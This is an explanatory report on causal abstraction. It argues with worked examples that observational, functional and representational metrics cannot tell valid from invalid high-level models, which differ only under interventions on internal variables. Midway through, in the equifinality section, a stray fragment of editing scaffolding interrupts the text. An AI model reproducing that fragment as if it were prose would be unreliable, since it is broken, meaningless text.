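# Why observational and functional metrics miss abstraction failures that appear only under interventions

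## What it means for a simple model to be a valid abstraction of a detailed one

Causal abstraction is the study of when a simple causal model of a system can stand in for a detailed one. A litre of gas contains roughly 10²² molecules, but we can predict whether a sealed tank will burst in a fire from temperature and pressure, without tracking each molecule. A political scientist may explain an election by blocs of voters instead of individual ballots, and a psychologist may explain an action by beliefs and desires instead of firing neurons. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar choice between detailed and simple models, since they can write down every number inside a network and still not understand what it computes.

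A simple model can reproduce every output of an undisturbed system and still misdescribe how the system's parts produce those outputs. The error appears only when someone changes a part. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, observe that scientists have no agreed measure of whether a high-level explanation is valid. Many candidate measures use only outputs, responses to inputs, or what an observer can read from the internal states. Whether such measures could ever detect the error depends on what "valid" means, which the theory of causal models defines precisely.

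### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, as the weather might in a model of traffic. Every other variable is endogenous and has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes. If no variable directly or indirectly causes itself, the exogenous values determine every endogenous value, which can be found by solving the equations in causal order. If the exogenous values are uncertain, a probability distribution over them determines a distribution over the endogenous variables.

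The equals sign in these equations works in one direction, like assignment in a computer program. The equation y = 2x means that x determines y, so forcing y to a new value does not change x.

Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. In the standard notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(m = 10) is the intervention that sets m to 10. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The room is light if either bulb is lit or if daylight comes in. Removing the first bulb implements do(B₁ = 0), where B₁ records whether that bulb is shining. The rule for when the room is light stays the same, but one of its inputs is now fixed at 0.

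They also attach to each model a list of allowed interventions. In their example, the experimenter can remove bulbs but has no curtains to block the daylight, so the list includes interventions on the bulbs but not on the daylight. The choice of list matters because a high-level model can be right about every intervention on a short list and wrong about one added later.

### Two explanations of one small system

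A system with three variables is enough to show the problem. An external input x sets an intermediate variable m through m = 2x + 1, and m sets the output y through y = 1.5m + 0.5. This is the low-level model, the detailed system that needs explaining.

Two high-level models are candidate explanations for it. Model A has the same chain, from x to m to y. In model B, x sets m and y separately, with m = 2x + 1 as before and y = 3x + 2. Model B's equation for y is the result of substituting 2x + 1 for m in the low-level equation. The two models differ in the role of m, which carries the influence of x to y in model A but has no effect on y in model B.

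| | Equation for m | Equation for y | y when x = 1 | y when x = 1, under do(m = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level model | m = 2x + 1 | y = 1.5m + 0.5 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Model A | m = 2x + 1 | y = 1.5m + 0.5 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Model B | m = 2x + 1 | y = 3x + 2 | 5 | 5 |

When x = 1 and there is no intervention, all three models give m = 3 and y = 5. If we then intervene to set m to 10, y rises to 1.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 15.5 in both the low-level model and model A. In model B, y stays at 5 because it does not depend on m. Model A is therefore a valid abstraction of the low-level model, and model B is not.

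### The abstraction map

Comparing models at different levels requires a rule that connects them, called an abstraction map. The map has two parts, a grouping and a set of value maps. The grouping assigns low-level variables to high-level ones. For each high-level variable, a value map takes the values of the low-level variables in its group and returns a single high-level value. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) distinguishes the two parts as a structural layer, which concerns which variables correspond, and a distributional layer, which concerns their values.

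Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of an election. Ninety-nine voters decide on a proposition after a campaign that may run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three blocs of 33, and members of a bloc respond to the advertisements in the same way. The grouping assigns each voter to a bloc, and the value map for a bloc adds up its votes in favour. The exact vote total becomes a high-level variable that records only which side won. The high-level model rightly omits much of the detail, so some low-level interventions have no counterpart in it. Forcing the third voter to vote yes is one of these, because it does not fix the total of that voter's bloc.

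The map may also leave out low-level variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, call these variables "forgotten" and prove that any map of this kind can be broken down into forgetting some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that need not be distinguished in the high-level model. Explanations of neural networks usually leave out most of the network, on the view that a small part of it produces the behavior being explained. Méloux and colleagues point out that this is a strong empirical claim. Leaving a component out of an explanation amounts to claiming, perhaps falsely, that it has no effect on what the explanation covers.

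In the three-variable example, the map matches each high-level variable to the one low-level variable of the same name, keeps values unchanged, and leaves no variable unmapped. The problem with model B therefore does not come from the map.

### Two routes to the same answer

With a map in place, there are two ways to find out at the high level what a low-level intervention does. One is to intervene and then translate: carry out the intervention in the low-level model, let its equations run, and translate the results upward. The other is to translate and then intervene: find the high-level counterpart of the intervention, carry it out in the high-level model, and read off the results there. The high-level model is a valid abstraction when both routes always end in the same place. In symbols, with L for the low-level model, H for the high-level model and τ for the map,

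τ( L(u, do(i)) ) = H( τ(u), do(τ(i)) )

for every allowed intervention i and every setting u of the outside values. The left side is intervene-then-translate, and the right side is translate-then-intervene. Authors in this field like to draw the condition as a square:

```
high level:   do(m = 10)  ---- run model A ---------->  y = 15.5
                  ^                                        ^
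              translate                                translate
                  |                                        |
low level:    do(m = 10)  ---- run low-level model --->  y = 15.5
```

The square's bottom left corner is a low-level intervention, and its top right corner is a high-level result. We can get from one to the other by going along the bottom and then up, or up and then along the top. The diagram commutes when both routes give the same result. With model B on the top edge, the top route ends at y = 5, while the bottom route still ends at 15.5. An intervention for which the routes disagree is an abstraction failure, and one failure is enough to make an abstraction invalid.

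When someone sets m by hand, the low-level model gives y = 1.5m + 0.5 and model B gives y = 3x + 2. The gap between them is 1.5 times the distance between m and 2x + 1, the value m would have taken without the intervention. Model B therefore gives the correct y only when the intervention leaves m unchanged. At x = 1, the natural value of m is 3, and an intervention that moves m by 7 produces a gap of 10.5.

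The value map can also cause failures. It merges states, so one high-level intervention usually corresponds to many low-level ones, and the routes have to agree for all of them. Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical example. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and ran trials of diets that changed it. In some trials, higher cholesterol appeared to protect the heart, and in others it appeared to harm it. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, and by the current consensus LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount with opposite results. No equation linking total cholesterol to heart disease could fix this, because it would predict the same effect for both diets. The remedy is to keep the two types as separate variables.

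Adding variables together can sometimes still give a valid abstraction. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for a linear system in which many causes influence many effects and each set is replaced by its average. The two averages form a valid high-level model if every cause has the same total influence on the effects, and if interventions set all the causes or all the effects at once. A given change in the average of the causes then has the same effect on the average of the effects, whichever causes changed. LDL and HDL fail the first condition because their influences have opposite signs.

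### Validity belongs to two models and a map

Validity is therefore a property of a low-level model, a high-level model and the map between them, taken together. Suppose the map records m in units twice as large, so that a low-level value of 10 becomes a high-level 5. Model A, which was valid under the previous map, now fails because it gives y = 8 under do(m = 5), while the low-level model gives y = 15.5 under the corresponding do(m = 10). Changing Model A's equations to m = x + 0.5 and y = 3m + 0.5 makes it valid again. Rubenstein and colleagues note that one can fix any two of the three components and ask what the third must be.

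Whether an abstraction is valid also depends on which interventions are allowed. If we delete m from model B and leave it unmapped, only x and y remain, with y = 3x + 2. Another theorem of Rubenstein and colleagues implies that this two-variable model describes the system exactly, provided that nobody ever intervenes on m. If do(m = 10) is allowed, the model fails, because y changes without any corresponding change in the high-level model. The formula 3x + 2 is a correct summary of how y depends on x, but the further claim that m makes no difference to y is false.

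Interventions belong to models, but people perform actions in the world, so someone has to decide which actions count as which interventions. Suppose an experimenter forces m to 10 and y jumps to 15.5, contradicting model B. A defender of model B can reply that the experimenter must have disturbed y as well, so the action was not do(m = 10). *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) proves that if an action counts as the intended intervention only when the results fit the model, then every model that fits the undisturbed data passes, and no experiment can refute any of them. Researchers can avoid this by stating beforehand which actions implement which interventions. This is hard for diets but much easier for simulations and neural networks, where the experimenter can overwrite a stored number and check that nothing else has changed.

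### From exact to approximate abstraction

The formal definition first became stricter and later, in a different respect, looser. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the starting point, which they called an exact transformation, in 2017. Their definition covers probabilistic models, so it compares distributions. For every allowed intervention, the translated low-level distribution must equal the high-level one. The modeller can choose how to match low-level interventions to high-level ones separately from the map on values. The matching must reach every allowed high-level intervention and preserve order, so that if one low-level intervention extends another, its high-level counterpart also extends the other's counterpart.

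Beckers and Halpern argued that this freedom allows too many transformations. One of their examples has two models, each with two binary variables. In the first, X₁ causes X₂, which copies it. In the second, the variables are unrelated. If the modeller allows only interventions on X₁ in the first model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the second, then X₂ always equals X₁ in both. Matching these interventions makes each model count as a transformation of the other, even though only one contains a causal link. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a similar case in which an exact transformation survives the removal of a causal link from the high-level model. It also notes that the tie between the levels weakens as the modeller allows fewer interventions.

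Their remedy was to use the map on values to determine which interventions match. They also defined a strong version, which requires every high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart, and a constructive version, which also requires the low-level variables to fall into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, though some may be left unmapped. They conjectured that, under a few technical conditions, strong abstractions are always constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive. Méloux and colleagues use the constructive version throughout, whose map consists of the groups and the value maps.

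Neural networks may not meet the requirement of separate groups, because a network may spread one concept over many neurons that also represent other concepts. Geiger and colleagues therefore widened the notion of an intervention to include editing a variable's equation, not just replacing it with a constant. For example, an intervention can fix the tens digit of a number and let the usual equation determine the other digits.

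All these definitions are exact, so any discrepancy, however small, makes the abstraction invalid. Hardly any scientific model would meet that standard. Even the ideal gas law is slightly wrong about every real gas. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the example of a climate model that predicts El Niño, a warming of the equatorial Pacific, from a coarse summary of wind patterns. The model is informative but never exactly right. The paper proposes using a chosen distance between high-level states to measure the gap between the results of the two routes, then taking the largest gap over all allowed interventions and all settings of the outside values. If the largest gap is at most α, the high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction, and exact abstraction is the case where α = 0. If x can run from 0 to 4 and m from 1 to 10, the largest gap is 0 for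 model A and 13.5 for model B, where it occurs in y when x = 0 and someone sets m to 10.

Judging an abstraction by its worst case can be too strict. As Beckers and colleagues point out, a person who sets a room to 70°F does not intend one corner to be scorching and the rest frozen, even if the average is 70°F. They therefore also define a version that weights each low-level intervention by how likely someone is to use it to carry out the high-level one. Geiger and colleagues generalise further by allowing any probability distribution over interventions and any summary of the resulting scores, such as the mean. They illustrate this with a high-level model that can add only multiples of ten. Rounding 17 and 25 down gives 10 + 20 = 30, whereas the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The model's answer is ten too low whenever the final digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100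 possible pairs of digits, so its average error is 4.5.

A graded score is more useful than a yes or no, but it requires choices that the exact definition does not, such as which interventions to test and how to combine their errors. Suppose one test in a hundred sets m to 10 while x is 1, and the other ninety-nine change only x. Model B's worst error is 10.5, but its average error is 0.105, which could be mistaken for rounding error. Without that one test, model B scores the same as model A.

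## What observational, functional and representational metrics read

Computing a validity score requires running the two models and keeping some of the resulting values, which form the metric's record. Most candidate metrics can be classified by what the experimenter sets (nothing, the inputs, or a variable inside the system) and by whether the record contains only outputs or internal values too.

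| Family | Set from outside | Values kept | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Nothing; inputs arrive as they naturally do | Outputs | Mean squared error, R², KL divergence, maximum mean discrepancy |
| Functional | Inputs | Outputs | Sobol indices, infidelity, relational fidelity |
| Representational | Nothing inside | Internal values | Probing accuracy, representational similarity, information bottleneck |
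| Interventional | Internal variables | Outputs, sometimes internal values | Interchange intervention accuracy, Causal Abstraction Error |

Both examples in the last row require overwriting values inside the low-level model. The other three families leave its internal equations unchanged.

### Observational scores

The simplest comparison runs both models on the same inputs and averages the squared gap between their outputs:

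MSE = E[ (L(u) − H(u))² ]

Here u is an input drawn from the natural distribution, L(u) is the low-level output translated into high-level terms, and H(u) is the high-level output. The average weights inputs by how often they occur in that distribution, so errors on rare inputs add little to it. A model that is off by 10 on one input in a thousand and exact on the rest has a mean squared error of 0.1.

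Squared error depends on the units of the output. R², the coefficient of determination, removes them by dividing by the spread of the low-level outputs around their mean L̄:

R² = 1 − Σ(L(u) − H(u))² / Σ(L(u) − L̄)²

A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Engineers who fit models to measurements of a machine use scores like these, and so do programs that search for a formula to fit a dataset. They keep the candidate with the lowest error on data held back from the fitting, which works well for finding a good predictor. Since a complicated enough formula can fit anything, modellers often add a penalty for complexity, as in the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria. Models A and B have four coefficients each, so a penalty on the number of coefficients would not separate them.

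If the system is random, two runs on the same input can differ, so it makes more sense to compare whole distributions of outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this for a low-level distribution P and a high-level distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

It is 0 only when the distributions are the same. It becomes infinite if the low-level model ever produces a value that the high-level model rules out, however close the high-level model's nearest value may be. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does take closeness into account, and we can estimate it directly from samples:

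MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here, y and y′ are independent low-level outputs, z and z′ are independent high-level outputs, and k is a similarity function that is 1 for equal values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The terms cancel if outputs from different models are as similar as outputs from the same model.

Neither distributional score depends on which input produced which output. Suppose x is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The system from the running example then produces 2, 5, 8 and 11. A model with y = 11 − 3x produces the same four values in reverse order, so its KL divergence and MMD are both 0, although its mean squared error is 45.

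For systems that change over time, analysts compare whole trajectories. They may average the squared error over time steps, stretch one series to line up with the other before comparing them (dynamic time warping), or compare their dominant frequencies.

### Functional scores

Natural inputs often vary together, in which case comparing outputs cannot show which input matters. Suppose a system computes y = 3x₁, and a second input, x₂, always equals x₁ in natural data. A model that computes y = 3x₂ has zero error on every natural input. But if we set x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0, the system outputs 3 and the model outputs 0. Functional metrics are designed to detect this kind of mistake.

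Sobol indices divide up the variance of the output among the inputs. The first-order index of input i is

S_i = Var( E[y | x_i] ) / Var(y)

The first-order index of x_i measures how much the average of y, taken over all the other inputs with x_i held fixed, changes as x_i takes different values. If y = x₁ + 2x₂, and the inputs are independent with equal variance, the indices are 0.2 and 0.8. Higher-order indices capture interactions. When y is the exclusive-or of two fair coin flips, knowing one coin leaves the average of y at one half, so both first-order indices are 0 and all the variance belongs to the interaction. To pass a validity test based on these indices, the high-level model should have the same indices as the low-level one. The model with y = 3x₂ fails because its indices are 0 and 1, while the system's are 1 and 0.

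Infidelity works locally, around one input. Its original purpose was to check an attribution, a list φ of numbers that state how much each input contributes to a model's output:

INFD = E[ ( δ·φ − (f(u) − f(u − δ)) )² ]

The term δ·φ is the change in output that the attribution predicts for a small change δ in the input, and the bracket after it is the actual change. Méloux and colleagues adapt this to compare two models. They nudge one input at a time, divide the change in output by the size of the nudge, and take the squared difference between the two models' results. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining individual predictions, use a similar record of how outputs change with inputs. For one of their test systems, a simulated MOS 6502 microprocessor, Méloux and colleagues nudge only the contents of registers, because adding 1 to an instruction's code turns it into a different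 instruction, which would make even a correct explanation look wrong.

Relational fidelity compares changes in output rather than the outputs themselves. It is the correlation between L(u′) − L(u) and H(u′) − H(u) across many sampled pairs of inputs u and u′. A constant offset or a change of scale doesn't affect the correlation, so a model whose output is always ten times too large still scores 1. The metric suits a modeller who wants to know which changes matter more than others and has little interest in absolute values.

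### Interventions that stop at the inputs

Functional metrics do involve interventions, but only on the inputs. Setting x to 2 is an intervention, do(x = 2), in the same sense as for any other variable. In the running example, m equals 2x + 1 whatever value the experimenter gives x, so the experimenter never learns what y would be if m had a value other than 2x + 1. Critics who say that non-interventional metrics miss abstraction failures must therefore mean failures that appear under interventions on internal variables.

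Setting an input and waiting for it to occur naturally often give the same result. In the running example, nothing causes x, so y is 8 when x is 2, whether someone set x or it took that value naturally. Functional metrics add coverage, because the experimenter can try rare inputs and combinations that never occur in nature. Observational and functional metrics can therefore differ little in practice. For example, Méloux and colleagues computed even their observational scores by setting variables that have no causes within the model and reading the designated outputs.

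Which variables count as inputs depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A researcher could split the low-level model in two and test the second half alone, with m as an input. Sensitivity scores for that half would show that y depends on m. But in the whole system, this test is an intervention on m, because the researcher sets its value from outside.

### Representational scores

We can also examine the low-level system's internal states without intervening on them. If a high-level model contains a variable m, we can at least check whether those states encode the value of m anywhere.

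A probe does this by prediction. Let h(u) be the internal state of the low-level system on input u, such as the activations of one layer of a neural network, and let V(u) be the value of the high-level variable. On one set of inputs, the researcher chooses weights w and an offset b to minimise

Σ( w·h(u) + b − V(u) )²

and then measures how well the predictor does on new inputs. For a variable with categories, the predictor is a classifier, and probing accuracy is the share of new cases it gets right. Neuroscientists do the same with brain recordings under the name multivariate pattern analysis. A probe is a good way to find out where information is available. A failed linear probe is also informative, since it tells the researcher not to expect the variable in that place in any simple form.

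However, a probe can succeed trivially. Méloux and colleagues note that probing accuracy is always at its maximum when the high-level variable is just a continuous low-level variable under the same name. This is true of the running example, where a linear probe could even recover m from x alone because m = 2x + 1.

Representational similarity analysis avoids matching individual variables. For each model, the researcher computes the distance between the internal states for every pair of inputs i and j,

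D(i, j) = distance( h(u_i), h(u_j) )

and then correlates the two tables of distances. Both tables have one row per input, so the method can compare systems with very different parts, such as a brain and a neural network. The score is high when inputs that one system treats as similar are also similar in the other.

The information bottleneck scores an intermediate variable T by how much it keeps and how useful that is:

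I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

I(X; T) is the mutual information between the input and T, the number of bits of information that one gives about the other. I(T; Y) is the same quantity for T and the output. A good summary has a low score because it drops most of the input and keeps what predicts the output. β sets the weight of prediction relative to compression. The score therefore helps decide which details to discard, but it doesn't distinguish a T that causes the output from one that merely accompanies a cause.

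A score's name can be misleading about which category it belongs to. A "causal" version of the information bottleneck replaces I(T; Y) with the reduction in uncertainty about Y when someone sets T from outside, so its data include interventions. Complexity shift, which Méloux and colleagues also place in the information-theoretic family, perturbs the inputs and compares how compressible the outputs become. It is a functional score by the two questions above because it doesn't require looking inside the system.

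### Scoring models A and B

We can now apply all of these metrics to Models A and B. At x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the low-level model gives m = 1, 3, 5, 7 and y = 2, 5, 8, 11. Both high-level models give exactly the same values.

A third candidate, Model C, helps show that the scores can reveal an error. It has the correct chain from x to m to y and the correct equation for m, but uses y = 2m instead of y = 1.5m + 0.5. Its outputs are 2, 6, 10 and 14. In the table, the four inputs are equally likely, and MMD uses the Gaussian similarity k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/18).

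| Score against the low-level model | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| R² | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| MMD² | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Difference in Sobol index of x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in y per unit of x (system: 3) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Infidelity, two-model version | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Relational fidelity (correlation) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
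| Error of a linear probe for m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Representational similarity of m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bits that m carries about x, and about y | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Every observational score detects the error in model C, as does infidelity. The Sobol index does not, because with a single input it is 1 for any deterministic model whose output varies. Relational fidelity misses the error because it ignores scale, and the representational scores miss it because m is correct.

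Models A and B tie on every row. The last row is perhaps the most revealing. In model B, m has no influence on y but carries two bits of information about it, because x determines both.

Where the table's scores for the two faulty models differ, model B does better than model C. An intervention on m reverses the order. With x = 1 and m set to 10, model C gives y = 20, an error of 4.5, while model B's error is 10.5.

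### Equifinality

People who build simulations use the word "equifinality" when different mechanisms produce the same behavior. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, the hydrologist Beven (2005) traces the word to geomorphology, the study of landforms, where similar hills and valleys can result from quite different processes and histories. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy used it in general systems theory, and Beven brought it into environmental modelling in 1993.

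Beven argues that many different models of a river catchment or a soil fit the available data acceptably and are hard to reject. In one of his examples, a random search over twelve parameters of a soil acidification model found many settings that kept the predicted concentrations within acceptable limits. He also thinks modellers tend to make the problem worse by adding processes to a model to test rival ideas about what happens underground. Each process adds new parameters, often without any new measurements to constrain them.

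text's absence of one, so none is used. The last sentence states the limitation that ties the paragraph to the report's topic, so it stays.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Social scientists face the same problem. *A modular modelling framework for hypotheses testing in the simulation of urbanisation* (2015) warns that a model of growing cities can perform well without containing the mechanisms that operate in real cities, because several models can produce the same result. It therefore builds models from interchangeable mechanisms and judges every combination by the same criteria. In *Addressing Equifinality in Agent-based Modeling*, Choi, Crooks and colleagues (2024) focus instead on choosing parameters. They use several kinds of observation for a pedestrian simulation, including how many grid cells each person crosses and how many people occupy each cell. Adding kinds of observation can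 rule out more candidate parameters, but all of these observations still describe how the crowd behaves when undisturbed.

Comparing outputs sometimes exposes a difference in mechanism. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) tried to reproduce the results of one simulation of cultural change inside another, a process they call docking. In the original model, villages on a grid copy cultural traits from their neighbours, more readily the more they already have in common. They stripped down the second model, a much larger artificial society called Sugarscape, and gave it the same copying rule. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the numbers of surviving cultures were statistically indistinguishable. The exception was a 20 × 20 grid, where an average of 16.25 cultures survived in the original and 9.23 in Sugarscape.

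The team attributed the discrepancy to a detail they had noticed earlier but judged too small to matter. The original model picked a village at random for each step, so some acted several times before others had acted once. Sugarscape worked through a shuffled list of all the villages before starting again. When the team removed this difference, the discrepancy disappeared. The same difference had been present on the 5 × 5 and 10 × 10 grids, but forty runs of each model had not revealed it. Axtell and colleagues also point out that such tests give researchers an awkward incentive to do fewer runs, because fewer runs make a difference harder to detect and two models easier to declare equivalent.

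They distinguish three standards of equivalence between models. Two models may produce identical numbers, statistically indistinguishable distributions, or only the same relationships among their results, such as a quantity that falls as the population grows. These standards correspond roughly to squared error, the distributional scores and relational fidelity, and all three concern model outputs. Collins, Koehler and Lynch (2024), in *Methods That Support the Validation of Agent-Based Models*, review nine validation methods, including docking, and report that the field has no universally accepted approach. *Models we Can Trust* (2021) finds little agreement even on when two simulations count as the same. It discusses bisimulation, a much stricter notion from computer science that requires each system to be able to match every step the other takes, but judges it inadequate for social simulation.

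Much of the equifinality in this literature comes from imperfect data. Beven's models remain plausible partly because rainfall and river flow are hard to measure, and Axtell's team might have caught the discrepancy on the smaller grids with more runs. The outputs of models A and B, however, are noiseless and agree exactly at every value of x, so testing more inputs would not distinguish them.

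## The argument, premise by premise

Models A and B tie on every score in the table, and more scores of the same kinds would not separate them. The reason is a short argument:

1. A metric's score depends only on its record.
2. Some valid and invalid high-level models produce the same record.
3. The metric therefore gives those models the same score.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. If a score is a function of the record, equal records give equal scores, whichever function we choose. Moving the pass mark, taking more samples or switching to a better estimator only changes the function. Line 2 needs a separate proof for each kind of record.

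### What a score can depend on

Many metrics are random because they sample inputs or train a probe from random initial weights. For these metrics, premise 1 means that the record fixes the probability of each possible score. If a valid model reaches the pass mark 95 times in 100, an invalid model with the same record reaches it equally often. With larger samples, both scores vary less and converge to the same value.

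A metric might try to break the tie by preferring simpler equations. A complexity penalty depends on the high-level model's equations as well as its outputs, so it can score two models differently even when all their values agree. But a model's simplicity is unrelated to its validity, as two experiments by Méloux and colleagues show. One uses the low-level system from the running example, in which m affects y, so model B is the invalid explanation. In the other, the low-level system has m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2, so m has no effect on y and model A is the invalid explanation.

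| Low-level system | Model A (m affects y) | Model B (m has no effect on y) |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1.5m + 0.5 | valid | invalid |
| y = 3x + 2 | invalid | valid |

Both systems produce the same x, m and y on every input. A score that ranks model A higher is right about the top row and wrong about the bottom row, and the reverse is true of a score that ranks model B higher.

### Different insides, same outputs

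Observational and functional metrics read only outputs, and for them the proof of premise 2 takes one line of algebra. Suppose a system computes an intermediate value m = h(x) and then an output y = f(m). Choose any invertible function g, and write g⁻¹ for the function that undoes it. Now build a rival model with

m = g(h(x)) and y = f(g⁻¹(m)).

For every x, including rare or contrived inputs that an experimenter chooses, the rival outputs y = f(g⁻¹(g(h(x)))) = f(h(x)), the same as the system. The rival therefore scores perfectly on squared error, KL divergence, Sobol indices and infidelity. But under do(m = v), the system outputs f(v) and the rival outputs f(g⁻¹(v)).

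Méloux and colleagues give an example of this. Their system computes m = 2x and then outputs m + 3. The invalid explanation computes m = 3x and then outputs (2/3)m + 3, so g is multiplication by 1.5. Both output 2x + 3, but if someone sets m to 6, the system returns 9 and the invalid explanation returns 7.

There are many such rivals. If m has ten possible values and all of them occur, g can be any of the 3,628,800 reorderings of those values. All but one of these give a model that is wrong about m on some input but still predicts the output correctly on every input. In a system with several intermediate steps, a different g can be used at each step.

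The map under test keeps values unchanged, so someone who wanted an output of 9 and trusted the rival would set m to 9, and the system would return 12. A defender could reply that the rival has only changed the units of m. A value map that multiplied by 1.5 would make the rival valid, but that is a different map from the one under test.

Some metrics that use internal values detect this rival. Comparing the values directly shows that m is 2x in the system and 3x in the model. A linear probe misses the difference because it can recover 3x from 2x perfectly, and representational similarity misses it because it ignores uniform changes of scale. A proof that covers every representational metric requires a case where the internal values match exactly.

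### Matching the internal values as well

Keep m = 2x + 1, as in the running example, and let

y = 3x + 2 + c(m − 2x − 1),

where c is any fixed number. In an undisturbed run the bracket is 0, so y = 3x + 2 whatever c is. If someone sets m by hand, the bracket is no longer 0, and each extra unit of m changes y by c.

| c | Equation for y, simplified | y when x = 1 | y when x = 1, under do(m = 10) |
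|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | y = 5x − m + 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 0 (model B) | y = 3x + 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 (model A) | y = 1.5m + 0.5 | 5 | 15.5 |
| 3 | y = 3m − 3x − 1 | 5 | 26 |

The models in this family agree on x, m and y at every input, but only the one with c = 1.5 matches the system under interventions. Even a complete record of every variable's value on every possible input would be the same for the valid model and for infinitely many invalid ones. Observational, functional and representational metrics all compute their scores from some part of that record, so combining them does not distinguish the valid model from the others.

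We can draw x and m as the axes of a flat map, with y as the height above it. Undisturbed runs all lie above the line m = 2x + 1, and the record gives the height along that line. Each value of c corresponds to a flat sheet through those points, and the sheets meet there like the pages of a book at its spine. Setting x moves us along the spine, while setting m moves us away from it, where the sheets have different heights.

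The trick needs only an equation that holds in every undisturbed run, and every deterministic step provides one. If a step computes m = h(x), then m − h(x) is 0 in all undisturbed runs, so adding any multiple of it to a later step doesn't change those runs.

### What noise can reveal

The second proof does fail for some systems. Suppose that m = 2x + 1 + u, where u is a random disturbance unrelated to x or to anything else that affects y. The bracket now equals u, and

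y = 3x + 2 + cu.

Let x be 1 and let u be −1 or +1 with equal probability, so m is 2 or 4. In model A, y is 3.5 when m is 2 and 6.5 when m is 4. In model B, y is 5 in both cases. Because the noise changes m while x stays fixed, we can find c without an intervention, as the slope of y against m among runs with the same x.

A metric can use the noise in m only if it reads m as well as the outputs, because a version of model B with its own random error of ±1.5 in y would also produce 3.5 and 6.5 equally often. The noise in m also has to be large enough. If it has a standard deviation of 0.01, and y has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, then estimating c to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about a million runs. Even then, the estimate covers only small changes in m, so predicting the result of do(m = 10) requires assuming that the same straight line continues that far.

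A hidden common cause can remove this benefit entirely. Let u affect both variables, with m = 2x + 1 + u and y = 3x + 2 + 1.5u. Although m has no effect on y, among runs with the same x, y rises by 1.5 for each unit of m, as in the noisy version of model A. The two systems differ only under intervention. When x is 1 and someone sets m to 10, model A gives 15.5, while the system with the hidden cause still averages 5.

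Research on telling cause from effect relies on independence in the same way. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (2012) describes a method for two variables that works when the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise. In most such cases, no model of that form fits in the reverse direction. The paper calls independence the decisive assumption, because a model with noise that is only uncorrelated always exists.

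### Why deterministic systems lack this help

Most trained neural networks are deterministic when run, so the same input produces the same internal values every time, apart from rounding differences. Language models do sample words at random, but only after the last layer has produced its probabilities, so the sampling affects the next input and not how the network processes it. The internal values of these networks therefore vary only when the input varies.

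The input is not a reliable source of this noise. A high-level model usually describes only a few features of the input, and the other features may well change m while x stays fixed. But if those features also affect y by other routes, they behave like the hidden common cause above. To get noise that directly affects only m, the researcher would have to inject it, which is an intervention on m.

The point also applies to the mirror-image experiments. Méloux and colleagues draw a noise term on every variable in their diagrams, but their equations for these two experiments have none. The tie holds for the equations as written, but with independent noise in m, a metric computed from x, m and y together could tell the two systems apart.

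Determinism can also mislead methods that try to recover causes from passive data. The PC algorithm, a standard one, starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link when its two variables are statistically independent given some of the others. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) applies it to a three-variable chain whose first step is deterministic, as in the running example. The algorithm deletes the link between m and y because m adds no information about y once x is known. It also deletes the link between x and y because x adds none once m is known, which leaves the output y with no causes.

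The algorithm assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects a missing link in the causal structure. Deterministic steps create independences that don't come from missing links. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that we should expect nearly deterministic relations in climate data, where neighbouring grid points have almost the same values. Researchers have adapted several algorithms to detect deterministic relations. According to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), these algorithms still recover the structure only up to a class of graphs that fit the data equally well.

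### The causal hierarchy theorem

A general theorem shows that the examples so far are not rare exceptions, even though they are tiny and built for the purpose. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2022) sorts the facts about a causal model into three layers. Layer 1 contains the probabilities of what happens without intervention, and layer 2 contains the probabilities after interventions. Layer 3 contains counterfactuals, such as the probability that a patient who died untreated would have lived with treatment.

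One of their examples shows how far the lower two layers can diverge. In a simulated population, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, while 40% would survive if no one received it. The drug helps patients with natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors tend to give it to those it helps.

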